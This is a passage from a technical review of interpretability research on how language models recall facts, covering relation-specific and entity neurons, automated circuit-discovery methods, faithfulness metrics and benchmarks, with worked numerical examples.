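The comparison can also be the search itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked whether some neurons respond to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", regardless of which company the question is about. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, which have about 7 and 13 billion weights, and 12 relations with more than 300 facts each. The search worked as follows:

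1. Set aside 50 facts per relation for testing.
2. Turn the remaining facts into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and keep those that the model answers correctly.
3. Add four times as many prompts about other relations.
4. Record each neuron's activation on every prompt, averaged over the tokens.
5. Rank the neurons by how well their activation separates the relation from the others, and keep the top 3,000.

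The ranking uses average precision. For each neuron, this means sorting the prompts from highest to lowest activation, calculating the share of CEO prompts up to and including each CEO prompt, and averaging those shares. With two CEO prompts and eight others, a neuron that puts the CEO prompts first and third scores $(1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$, and one that puts them first and second scores 1.

Liu and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than the rest of the literature. A Llama MLP computes each inner unit by combining the outputs of two matrices. The researchers count each output of both matrices as a neuron, along with each output of the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. The 7B model has 835,584 neurons on this count, so 3,000 of them are about 0.4%.

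The search doesn't use the probability of the answer, so zeroing the neurons is a more independent test than it was for Dai and colleagues. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-out facts had different subjects, which rules out neurons tied to particular companies or people, but not neurons tied to particular answers. One relation links landmarks to continents, and there are so few continents that the same answers must appear in both the held-out facts and the facts used for the search. Neurons that favour the names of continents would therefore pass this test.

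The number of neurons that had to be zeroed to impair recall varied widely between relations. Zeroing 50 cut accuracy on questions about which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, but the 7B model still answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations with 50,000 zeroed. The researchers suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in attention heads, where the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads. Both results fit the idea that these searches partly find neurons for a set of possible answers.

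#### The cumulative effect

Accuracy fell further as the researchers zeroed more neurons. This could mean that each fact depends on a few neurons, some of which rank lower, or that the model can recall many facts without some of the neurons but not without all of them. To test which, the researchers took the 103 questions across the 12 relations that the 7B model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. They then zeroed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000. The model got 25 of the questions wrong. It failed the other 78 only when neurons from both groups were zeroed.

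So for most of these facts, none of the extra 2,000 neurons was decisive. Liu and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the conference version that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. How redundantly a fact is stored may depend on how often it appeared in the training data. In an open collection of text used as a stand-in for Llama-2's training data, facts that survived the removal were generally more common than facts that didn't. The difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 for the 7B).

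#### Effects on other relations and languages

The neurons found for one relation can also affect others. In the 7B model, the sets for a person's father and mother share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and zeroing the father set lowers accuracy on questions about mothers. Removing the neurons for constellations makes both models worse at naming a landmark's continent, which is harder to explain. In the 7B model, zeroing the neurons for any one of five other relations even improved accuracy on questions about mothers. The 13B model has a different pattern of overlaps and side effects, despite training on the same data.

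Prompts about one relation also share much of their wording, so a neuron that merely detects the letters "CEO" could rank highly. As a partial check, the researchers translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then zeroed the neurons they had found with English prompts. Accuracy dropped in nearly all the languages, which a detector of English words wouldn't explain. In one of the exceptions, removing the neurons for a landmark's country from the 13B model eliminated correct answers in English but not in German.

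*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* challenges this search, reporting that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation, which makes a fixed 3,000 hard to justify, and that the results depend on which internal signal is measured. Liu and colleagues' own checks support the second point. Zeroing only the neurons from one of the two input matrices had little effect, while zeroing only those from the other gave results close to the main ones. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons* also finds that the overlap between relations is structural, whereas Liu and colleagues had suggested that the father and mother sets might overlap because the questions concern many of the same people.

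### Neurons for an entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona and colleagues kept the entity constant instead. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The equivalent in a language model, an entity cell, would be a neuron that responds strongly to one person, place or work, whatever the prompt asks about it.

They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, among them Barack Obama, Paris and *Star Wars*. Their prompts had the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", with attributes such as age, founder and reputation. For each neuron they took the activation at the entity's name and standardised it, subtracting the neuron's average on 399 generic statements and dividing by its standard deviation there. If $z_i$ is the standardised activation on prompt $i$, the neuron's stability score is

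$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z_i)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_i}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell for that entity. An invented comparison with two prompts about Dublin shows what the score rewards:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic statements: mean, standard deviation | 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0.5 |
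| Activations on the two Dublin prompts | 2.0, 2.2 | 3.0, 9.0 |
| Standardised activations | 9.5, 10.5 | 6, 18 |
| Their mean and standard deviation | 10, 0.5 | 12, 6 |
| Stability score | 200 | 24 |

Neuron B responds more strongly on average, but A scores much higher because it responds almost equally to both prompts. A neuron can also score highly because its two activations happen to be close. One with standardised activations of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800, much higher than A, although its response is less than a third as strong as A's. Such chance matches matter because Yona and colleagues normally used only two prompts per entity, and the model has about half a million neurons. They acknowledge that so few prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable.

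However, the cells were too concentrated to be explained by luck. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5, whereas coincidences would have been scattered across all 28 layers. The score may favour early layers, because the vector at the entity's name contains little information from the surrounding words there, so the neurons that read it should vary less between prompts. But the design doesn't guarantee this result, since the same search generally found deeper and more spread-out cells in models from other families.

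#### Suppressing a cell

To test whether the model uses a cell, the researchers multiplied the cell's activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. For 131 of the 200 entities, the results passed their checks, which mainly required that the model stop answering correctly about the entity without breaking down in general. In their main example, suppressing Obama's cell damaged recall about Obama but left recall about Donald Trump comparatively unaffected.

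A factor of 0 is ordinary zero ablation. A negative factor flips the sign of the activation, so the neuron writes the opposite of its usual output. At −3, the change to the residual stream is four times as large as the change from removing the neuron, and such an activation may never occur in normal use. The test shows that the neuron's output direction matters for the entity, but it is weaker evidence that the model fails when the neuron is absent.

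#### Injecting a cell

The opposite test asks whether a cell is enough to bring back facts about an entity the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers replaced the entity's name in a question with "X". At X, they set all the neurons in the cell's layer to their average values over many entities, then set the cell itself to

$$\bar{a} + \alpha\,(a - \bar{a}),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is its average activation and $a$ is its activation for the right entity. Among the questions about the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test, they looked at the 109 that the model could answer when the name was present. Injecting the right cell recovered 63.3% of these answers. Inserting only the average values recovered 1.8%, as did injecting the cell of a different entity.

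The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is the best evidence in the study, because if any strong disturbance at X could produce the answer, the wrong cell would have helped too. One cell was enough for 41 of the 79 entities to pass, and using the top five cells added only one more entity.

The percentage is probably too high to be typical. The researchers tried nine values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 200 for each entity and reported the best. If a cell averages 0.5 and reaches 2.5 for its entity, an $\alpha$ of 200 sets it to 400.5. They say choosing $\alpha$ this way may be optimistic and propose using a fixed value next. The 109 questions also cover only entities that had already passed one causal test and answers the model already knew. The scoring mostly checks the first token of the answer, which could reward a vague association with the entity.

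#### Other names and other models

If a neuron represents an entity rather than a string of letters, different names for that entity should lead to the same neuron. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to neuron 10941 in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities.

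Some different entities in the list also share a cell, which shouldn't happen if each cell is for a particular entity. Madrid has the same cell as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy has the same cell as Helen of Troy. The search uses the activation at the end of the name, so in these cases it may have found a neuron for the last word. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells.

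The clear causal results come from Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, out of seven models. In Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family, the evidence was weaker, and the researchers illustrated suppression with London and Paris because Obama and Trump gave noisier results. Models from other families did worse still:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
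|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo, the best of the other families, suppressing a cell also affected the entity used as a control. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. All 200 entities were popular, so it's also unclear whether the findings apply to obscure ones. A model might have a single neuron for Paris but represent a small village through a combination of many.

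### An access point to facts

Even where the evidence for an entity cell is good, the cell seems to give access to facts rather than store them. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so Obama's cell can't by itself produce "Hawaii" for a question about his birthplace and "Michelle" for one about his wife. It can, however, put the residual stream into a state that means "Obama", from which later layers retrieve whatever the question requires. Yona and colleagues interpret the cells this way, as access points to factual circuits spread over the rest of the network. Suppressing Obama's cell would then make many facts about him unavailable at once without deleting any of them.

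*Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that at the final token, where the model produces its answer, information about the relation begins to control the output in the middle layers, and information about the entity does so only in the late layers. Its experiments covered four architectures and eight families of prompts, from facts about countries to plurals and verb tenses. This result need not conflict with the early position of entity cells, which act at the entity's name. A model can identify Obama in layer 2 at his name and still need most of its remaining layers to bring the relevant fact to the final token.

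## The view that circuits recall facts, and how circuits are found and scored

If Obama's cell only gives access to facts about him, an explanation of how the model recalls his birthplace has to include the components that use its output. More generally, a neuron depends on earlier components for its input and matters only if a later component or the final prediction uses its output. A list of MLP neurons also omits the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the position where the model answers. The argument for circuits is therefore that researchers should look for a unit that includes attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them.

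This view claims less about storage than the view that a few neurons express a fact. A circuit is a proposed set of connected components that turns the prompt into the answer, but it may not specify which component stores the link from Ireland to Dublin. Most searches treat a whole MLP as one node, so they can identify a layer but not particular neurons in it. However, the claim is easier to test, by disabling everything outside the circuit.

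### What a search needs

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that earlier researchers had followed by hand. They chose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They represented the model as a graph of components and connections. Then they repeatedly patched activations and removed the parts that did not matter. Search algorithms automate only the third step, so what they can find depends largely on the choices made in the first two.

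*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses attention heads and MLPs as nodes, along with one node for the input and one for the output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later one. Each head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that supplies the content it copies. Counting the edges into each input separately gives 32,491 edges.

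The prompts come in pairs. In Hanna and colleagues' test on capitals, a clean prompt such as "Tirana, the capital of" should be completed with "Albania", and the corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. To remove an edge, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives the receiving component the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt. Like any resampling test, this finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts, so the result is a circuit for telling Tirana from Brasilia.

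The search also needs a measure of how far the output has moved. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, here Albania minus Brazil. On the capitals task, GPT-2 small averages 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. The alternative, KL divergence, compares the full model's probabilities $P$ for all words with the altered model's probabilities $Q$:

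$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

If the full model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The logit difference compares only the two countries' logits, so it can stay high even if the altered model now gives "the" a higher probability than either country. KL divergence reflects that change, but it also penalises a circuit for giving Albania a higher probability than the full model does.

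### Cutting edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the complete graph and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go to the output node and take one of its incoming edges.
3. Replace that edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model.
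4. If the rise is smaller than $\tau$, cut the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Test the node's other incoming edges, then move to the node before it, until every node is done.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the cuts so far have produced a divergence of 0.050. The rule removes the next edge if cutting it would raise the divergence to 0.053, but keeps the edge if the divergence would rise to 0.075. The rule applies to each cut separately, so 200 cuts that each add 0.003 would add 0.6 in total without any reaching the threshold.

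ACDC did best on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues found it less dependable elsewhere. Its results varied with the metric and the replacement values, and in one case with the order in which it tested a node's incoming edges. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. On the Mary-and-John task, where the model must pick the right name from the prompt, ACDC found such heads only with KL divergence and very small thresholds.

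### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating the effect of each cut from a gradient. Their method, edge attribution patching or EAP, gives the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \nabla_v L.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how fast the loss changes as the input of $v$ changes on the clean prompt. The score is the size of the change multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The experimenter then keeps the edges with the largest absolute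 scores, so that edges that work against the answer are included.

In an invented example, $u$ outputs $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 2)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient at $v$ is $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The change is $(-2, 1)$, so the score is

$$(-2)(-0.1) + (1)(0.1) = 0.3.$$

The estimate is that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.3.

Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits that people had found by hand. EAP matched these circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were poor. When the task was to complete the documentation of Python functions, EAP's scores correlated only weakly with the exact effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large. The researchers suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order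 correction that also accounts for how the gradient changes.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

EAP can miss an important edge if the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt. It can't use KL divergence at all, because the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient there is zero too. Hanna and colleagues deal with both problems by borrowing from integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues had adapted to score neurons. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts:

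$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, each represented as a list of token vectors. The model can therefore also run on blends of the two, such as an input that is three-fifths Tirana and two-fifths Brasilia. Five points were enough in Hanna and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose the first entry of the gradient in the example above is −0.9, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1 at the five points, while the second entry is always 0.1. EAP uses only the gradient at the last point and gives 0.3. The average gradient is $(-0.5, 0.1)$, so EAP-IG gives $1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1$, nearly four times as much.

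This score blends the whole prompt and not just the activation in question, so unlike Dai and colleagues' score, it doesn't converge on the exact effect of a single ablation as the number of steps grows. Hanna and colleagues found that its estimates correlated more strongly with the exact values than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task, and agreed better with them on which few dozen edges mattered most. However, its estimates were not consistently closer to the exact values than EAP's.

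The methods differ enormously in cost. The table counts passes through the model for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Passes needed | Total for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | About 32,500 |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 3 |
| EAP-IG with five points | Six forward, five backward | 11 |

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth as exponential, but even quadratic growth requires far too much compute for a large model.

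### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if the model behaves much as before when an experimenter corrupts every edge outside it. Hanna and colleagues define the score as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ is the full model's result on the clean prompts, $b'$ is its result on the corrupted ones and $c$ is the circuit's result. On the capitals task, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.20 would score

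$$\frac{4.20 - (-6.72)}{6.12 - (-6.72)} = \frac{10.92}{12.84} \approx 0.85.$$

The researchers aimed for at least this level with 1–2% of the edges.

These percentages are easy to misread because a circuit with no preference between Albania and Brazil, meaning a logit difference of zero, would still score 52%. Wang and colleagues, who found the Mary-and-John circuit, instead divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. By that formula, the two invented circuits would score 69% and 0%.

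Hanna and colleagues compared the search methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six, and on the capitals task the gap was 0.2 or more at every circuit size. On the Mary-and-John task, however, circuits based on exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so much of EAP-IG's advantage may not depend on the points between the two prompts.

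These results also cast doubt on judging methods by how much their circuits overlap with ones people have found by hand, a measure on which EAP beat ACDC. The smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the nodes in the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit had a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%. Missing a single edge can greatly reduce faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, EAP underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP, which all the other methods kept, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

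The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so circuits are also judged on minimality and completeness. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, and complete if it has all the important ones, including those that work against the answer. (Completeness in integrated gradients is a different property, which concerns whether the scores add up.) As Hanna and colleagues describe it, Wang and colleagues tested completeness by disabling the same random components in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should respond in the same way. The test takes a lot of computation, and it's unclear which random components to choose.

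Redundancy shows why completeness matters for facts. If either of two heads can carry "Ireland" to the end of the prompt, a circuit containing only one of them can be faithful, because it still produces "Dublin", and minimal, because it fails without that head. But it is incomplete, because when that head is disabled in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still answers. ACDC would tend to return such a circuit. It would cut the first head it tests, because the second compensates, and then have to keep the second. EAP might miss both heads, since a small change to either one would barely affect the answer.

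### How the test changes the score

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how it is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retests the Mary-and-John circuit unchanged. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In their test, they replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit with mean values and kept each head in the circuit active only at the token positions their account assigned to it.

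| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Disable edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at specific token positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the specified token positions | Lower |
| Average the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

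The result above 100% is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so disabling all other edges at those positions is the closest test of what they proposed. Disabling only nodes tests the connections less strictly, because each head in the circuit can still send its output to other heads along edges outside the proposed circuit. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, presumably because the circuit leaves out something that normally reduces that lead.

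The order of averaging can change the score greatly. In an invented example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but the separate percentages are 75% and 500%, which average 288%. The real data contain individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the scores for the middle half of the prompts can span 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts, despite its respectable average.

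The score of a circuit for facts about athletes also depends on how components are replaced. The circuit is in Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and completes prompts such as "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of" with one of three sports. When every component in the model is replaced by its mean, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When every component is instead resampled from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model is never right, because the replacement activations push it towards the wrong sport. The circuit was also right 0% of the time with resampled values, but scored far better with means. This doesn't refute its discoverers, who wanted to find where recall takes place, not to isolate a complete circuit. But the claim that "the circuit recalls the sport" is incomplete unless it includes how the circuit was tested.

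### Making the test part of the claim

One response is to accept that the ablation helps define the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* supports this with Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so they know the correct circuit. One model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves them intact, but zero ablation destroys them. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

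Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampling but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so their algorithms appeared to fail. When the later researchers compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, all three search methods recovered it perfectly. They recommend that anyone who reports a circuit describe the test exactly, and test edges if the circuit is specified as edges.

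This resolves the contradictions between scores, but it narrows the claim from "this circuit recalls that Tirana is in Albania" to "this circuit is enough to distinguish Tirana from Brasilia when everything else behaves as it would for Brasilia". The narrower claim is clear and testable, but we learn much less from it about where the fact is. Two researchers who choose different contrasts may also find different circuits and both be right.

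### Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis

A precise claim can still be false, and a good score could also come from luck or a generous choice of size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. The tolerance they chose allows a probability between 40% and 60%.
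- **Independence:** after an experimenter removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- **Minimality:** the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. Each original edge should matter more than at least 90% of these presumably useless ones.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for instance by completing a surname that appeared earlier.

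| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The only two circuits that failed every test are from GPT-2 small. The others come from toy transformers, so the results give little reason to expect neat circuits in larger models. The tests are strict, though, and a circuit may fail the independence test because redundancy in the model leaves a trace of the task outside the circuit. Failures of minimality are more informative because they show which edges can be removed. Shi and colleagues removed about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence or independence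 test is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes if no problem is detected in the data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem.

Easier tests compared the circuits with random ones. The Mary-and-John and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size lacks a tenth of the edges and will usually have lost something essential. Removing each of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing an equal number of random edges from the rest of the model.

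When Shi and colleagues used resampled values to corrupt only the Greater-Than or the Mary-and-John circuit, the damage was greater than when they corrupted the entire model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by. They also find that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. None of the six circuits recalls a fact about the world, so the tests don't show how a circuit for facts would perform.

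### A common benchmark

Search methods need to be run on the same test to be compared. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fixed the models, the prompts and the corrupted version of each prompt, and kept some test questions private. Its circuit track covers the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

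So that the score doesn't depend on a convenient choice of circuit size, they measure faithfulness for circuits with 0.1% of the edges, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, then calculate two areas. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger when circuits do the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when circuits behave like the model. A faithfulness of 1.2 improves the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second, the same as a faithfulness of 0.8. Whether a faithfulness above 1 is good therefore depends on whether the aim is to find what helps the answer or to explain everything the model does.

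The table gives the distance from the model's behaviour for some of the methods, so lower is better. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
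| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Whole nodes, averaged gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG did best on average across both scores. A variant that blends internal activations instead of prompts came close but takes longer, because the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers. A method that learns which edges to switch off also came close, but it needs more memory. Choosing whole nodes did badly, probably because including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

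The results support the warning about ablations. When EAP searched with mean values, its distance on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small rose from 0.03 to 0.29. This is expected because the benchmark evaluates every circuit with activations from the corrupted prompts, which favors searches that use the same replacement.

On Qwen, exact patching did much worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each edge while all the others are intact, and the result, however accurate, may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed together.

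The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, to test whether a method finds the right edges. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73, while the variant that blends activations scored 0.81. So the method with the most faithful circuits on average was not the best at recovering the known circuit, although one small model is weak evidence.

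Of the tasks in the track, the science questions come closest to testing factual knowledge. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG in the table did worse on the harder science questions than on any other task with the same model. Some of the corrupted prompts also change the answer letters or their order, so the circuits may partly show how Llama picks a letter, not how it recalls the science. Good scores on this benchmark are evidence that a method finds working circuits, but don't yet establish that it can find the circuit for a fact.

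Later methods have improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which two approaches to finding circuits were particularly effective. One combines the results of several searches, and the other filters out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour is unstable.

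## What circuits for factual recall contain

The best-known detailed account of factual recall is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Attention heads have a much larger role in this account than in the earlier study, also led by Geva, that described MLPs as key-value memories.

### Recall in three steps

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". According to Geva and colleagues, the model does this as follows:

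1. **Enrichment.** At the last token of "Beats Music", the early MLPs add information about the company to the residual stream. They do this without any information about the question, because a token can't attend to later words such as "owned".
2. **Relation.** Attention heads carry information about "is owned by" to the last token, "by".
3. **Extraction.** Attention heads in the upper layers read from the enriched subject and write "Apple" at "by".

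The evidence comes from a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and from GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. For each model, the researchers used about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested when information reaches the last token by stopping that token from attending to chosen words. Because information blocked in one layer can get through in the next, the paper blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, which is why the paper concludes that the relation reaches the last token before the answer is extracted. Part of the 60% drop came from blocking the first token, which these models depend on heavily whatever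 word it is. When the last token could still attend to the first, the largest drop was 40%.

To test enrichment, the researchers converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at this position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

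The early MLPs clearly add something about the subject, but the measure counts words associated with the subject rather than facts about it. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A vector that represented only "South-East Asian politics" would also score well.

To measure extraction, the researchers checked whether the top word in an attention layer's output at the last token was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last token couldn't attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads weren't just copying the subject's most prominent association. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the rate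 fell by up to 50% when the heads received the subject's vector from an early layer instead.

Some of the heads may store facts themselves. A head has a fixed matrix that converts what it reads into what it writes, so Geva and colleagues could look up what it would write for a given token. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions, a head's matrix linked a token in the subject's name to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". This contradicts the view that attention only moves information between tokens. But another example links the "van" in Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian, to "Amsterdam", which looks more like a guess based on the form of his name than a fact about him.

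The roles of MLPs and attention may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen-type models are concentrated more in attention. The entity cells described earlier, however, are early MLP neurons in a Qwen model. Both findings could be true if those neurons identify the entity and attention heads supply most of the facts.

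### Adding up partial answers

On the three-step account, the relation tells the heads which fact to extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and measured how much each component added directly to the score of each possible answer. Because a head sums what it reads from different tokens, they could also separate what it drew from the subject from what it drew from the relation. Four kinds of component raised the right answer:

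- **Subject heads** read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it. They often do so regardless of the question, and one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** read from "country" and promote many countries, with little regard for the landmark.
- **Mixed heads** read from both and tend to favour the right answer.
- **MLPs** at the last token promote many countries, again without favouring the right one.

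An invented example with three candidate answers shows how these contributions combine. The last column gives the probability the model would assign to Italy if it used only the values in that row.

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 | 26% |
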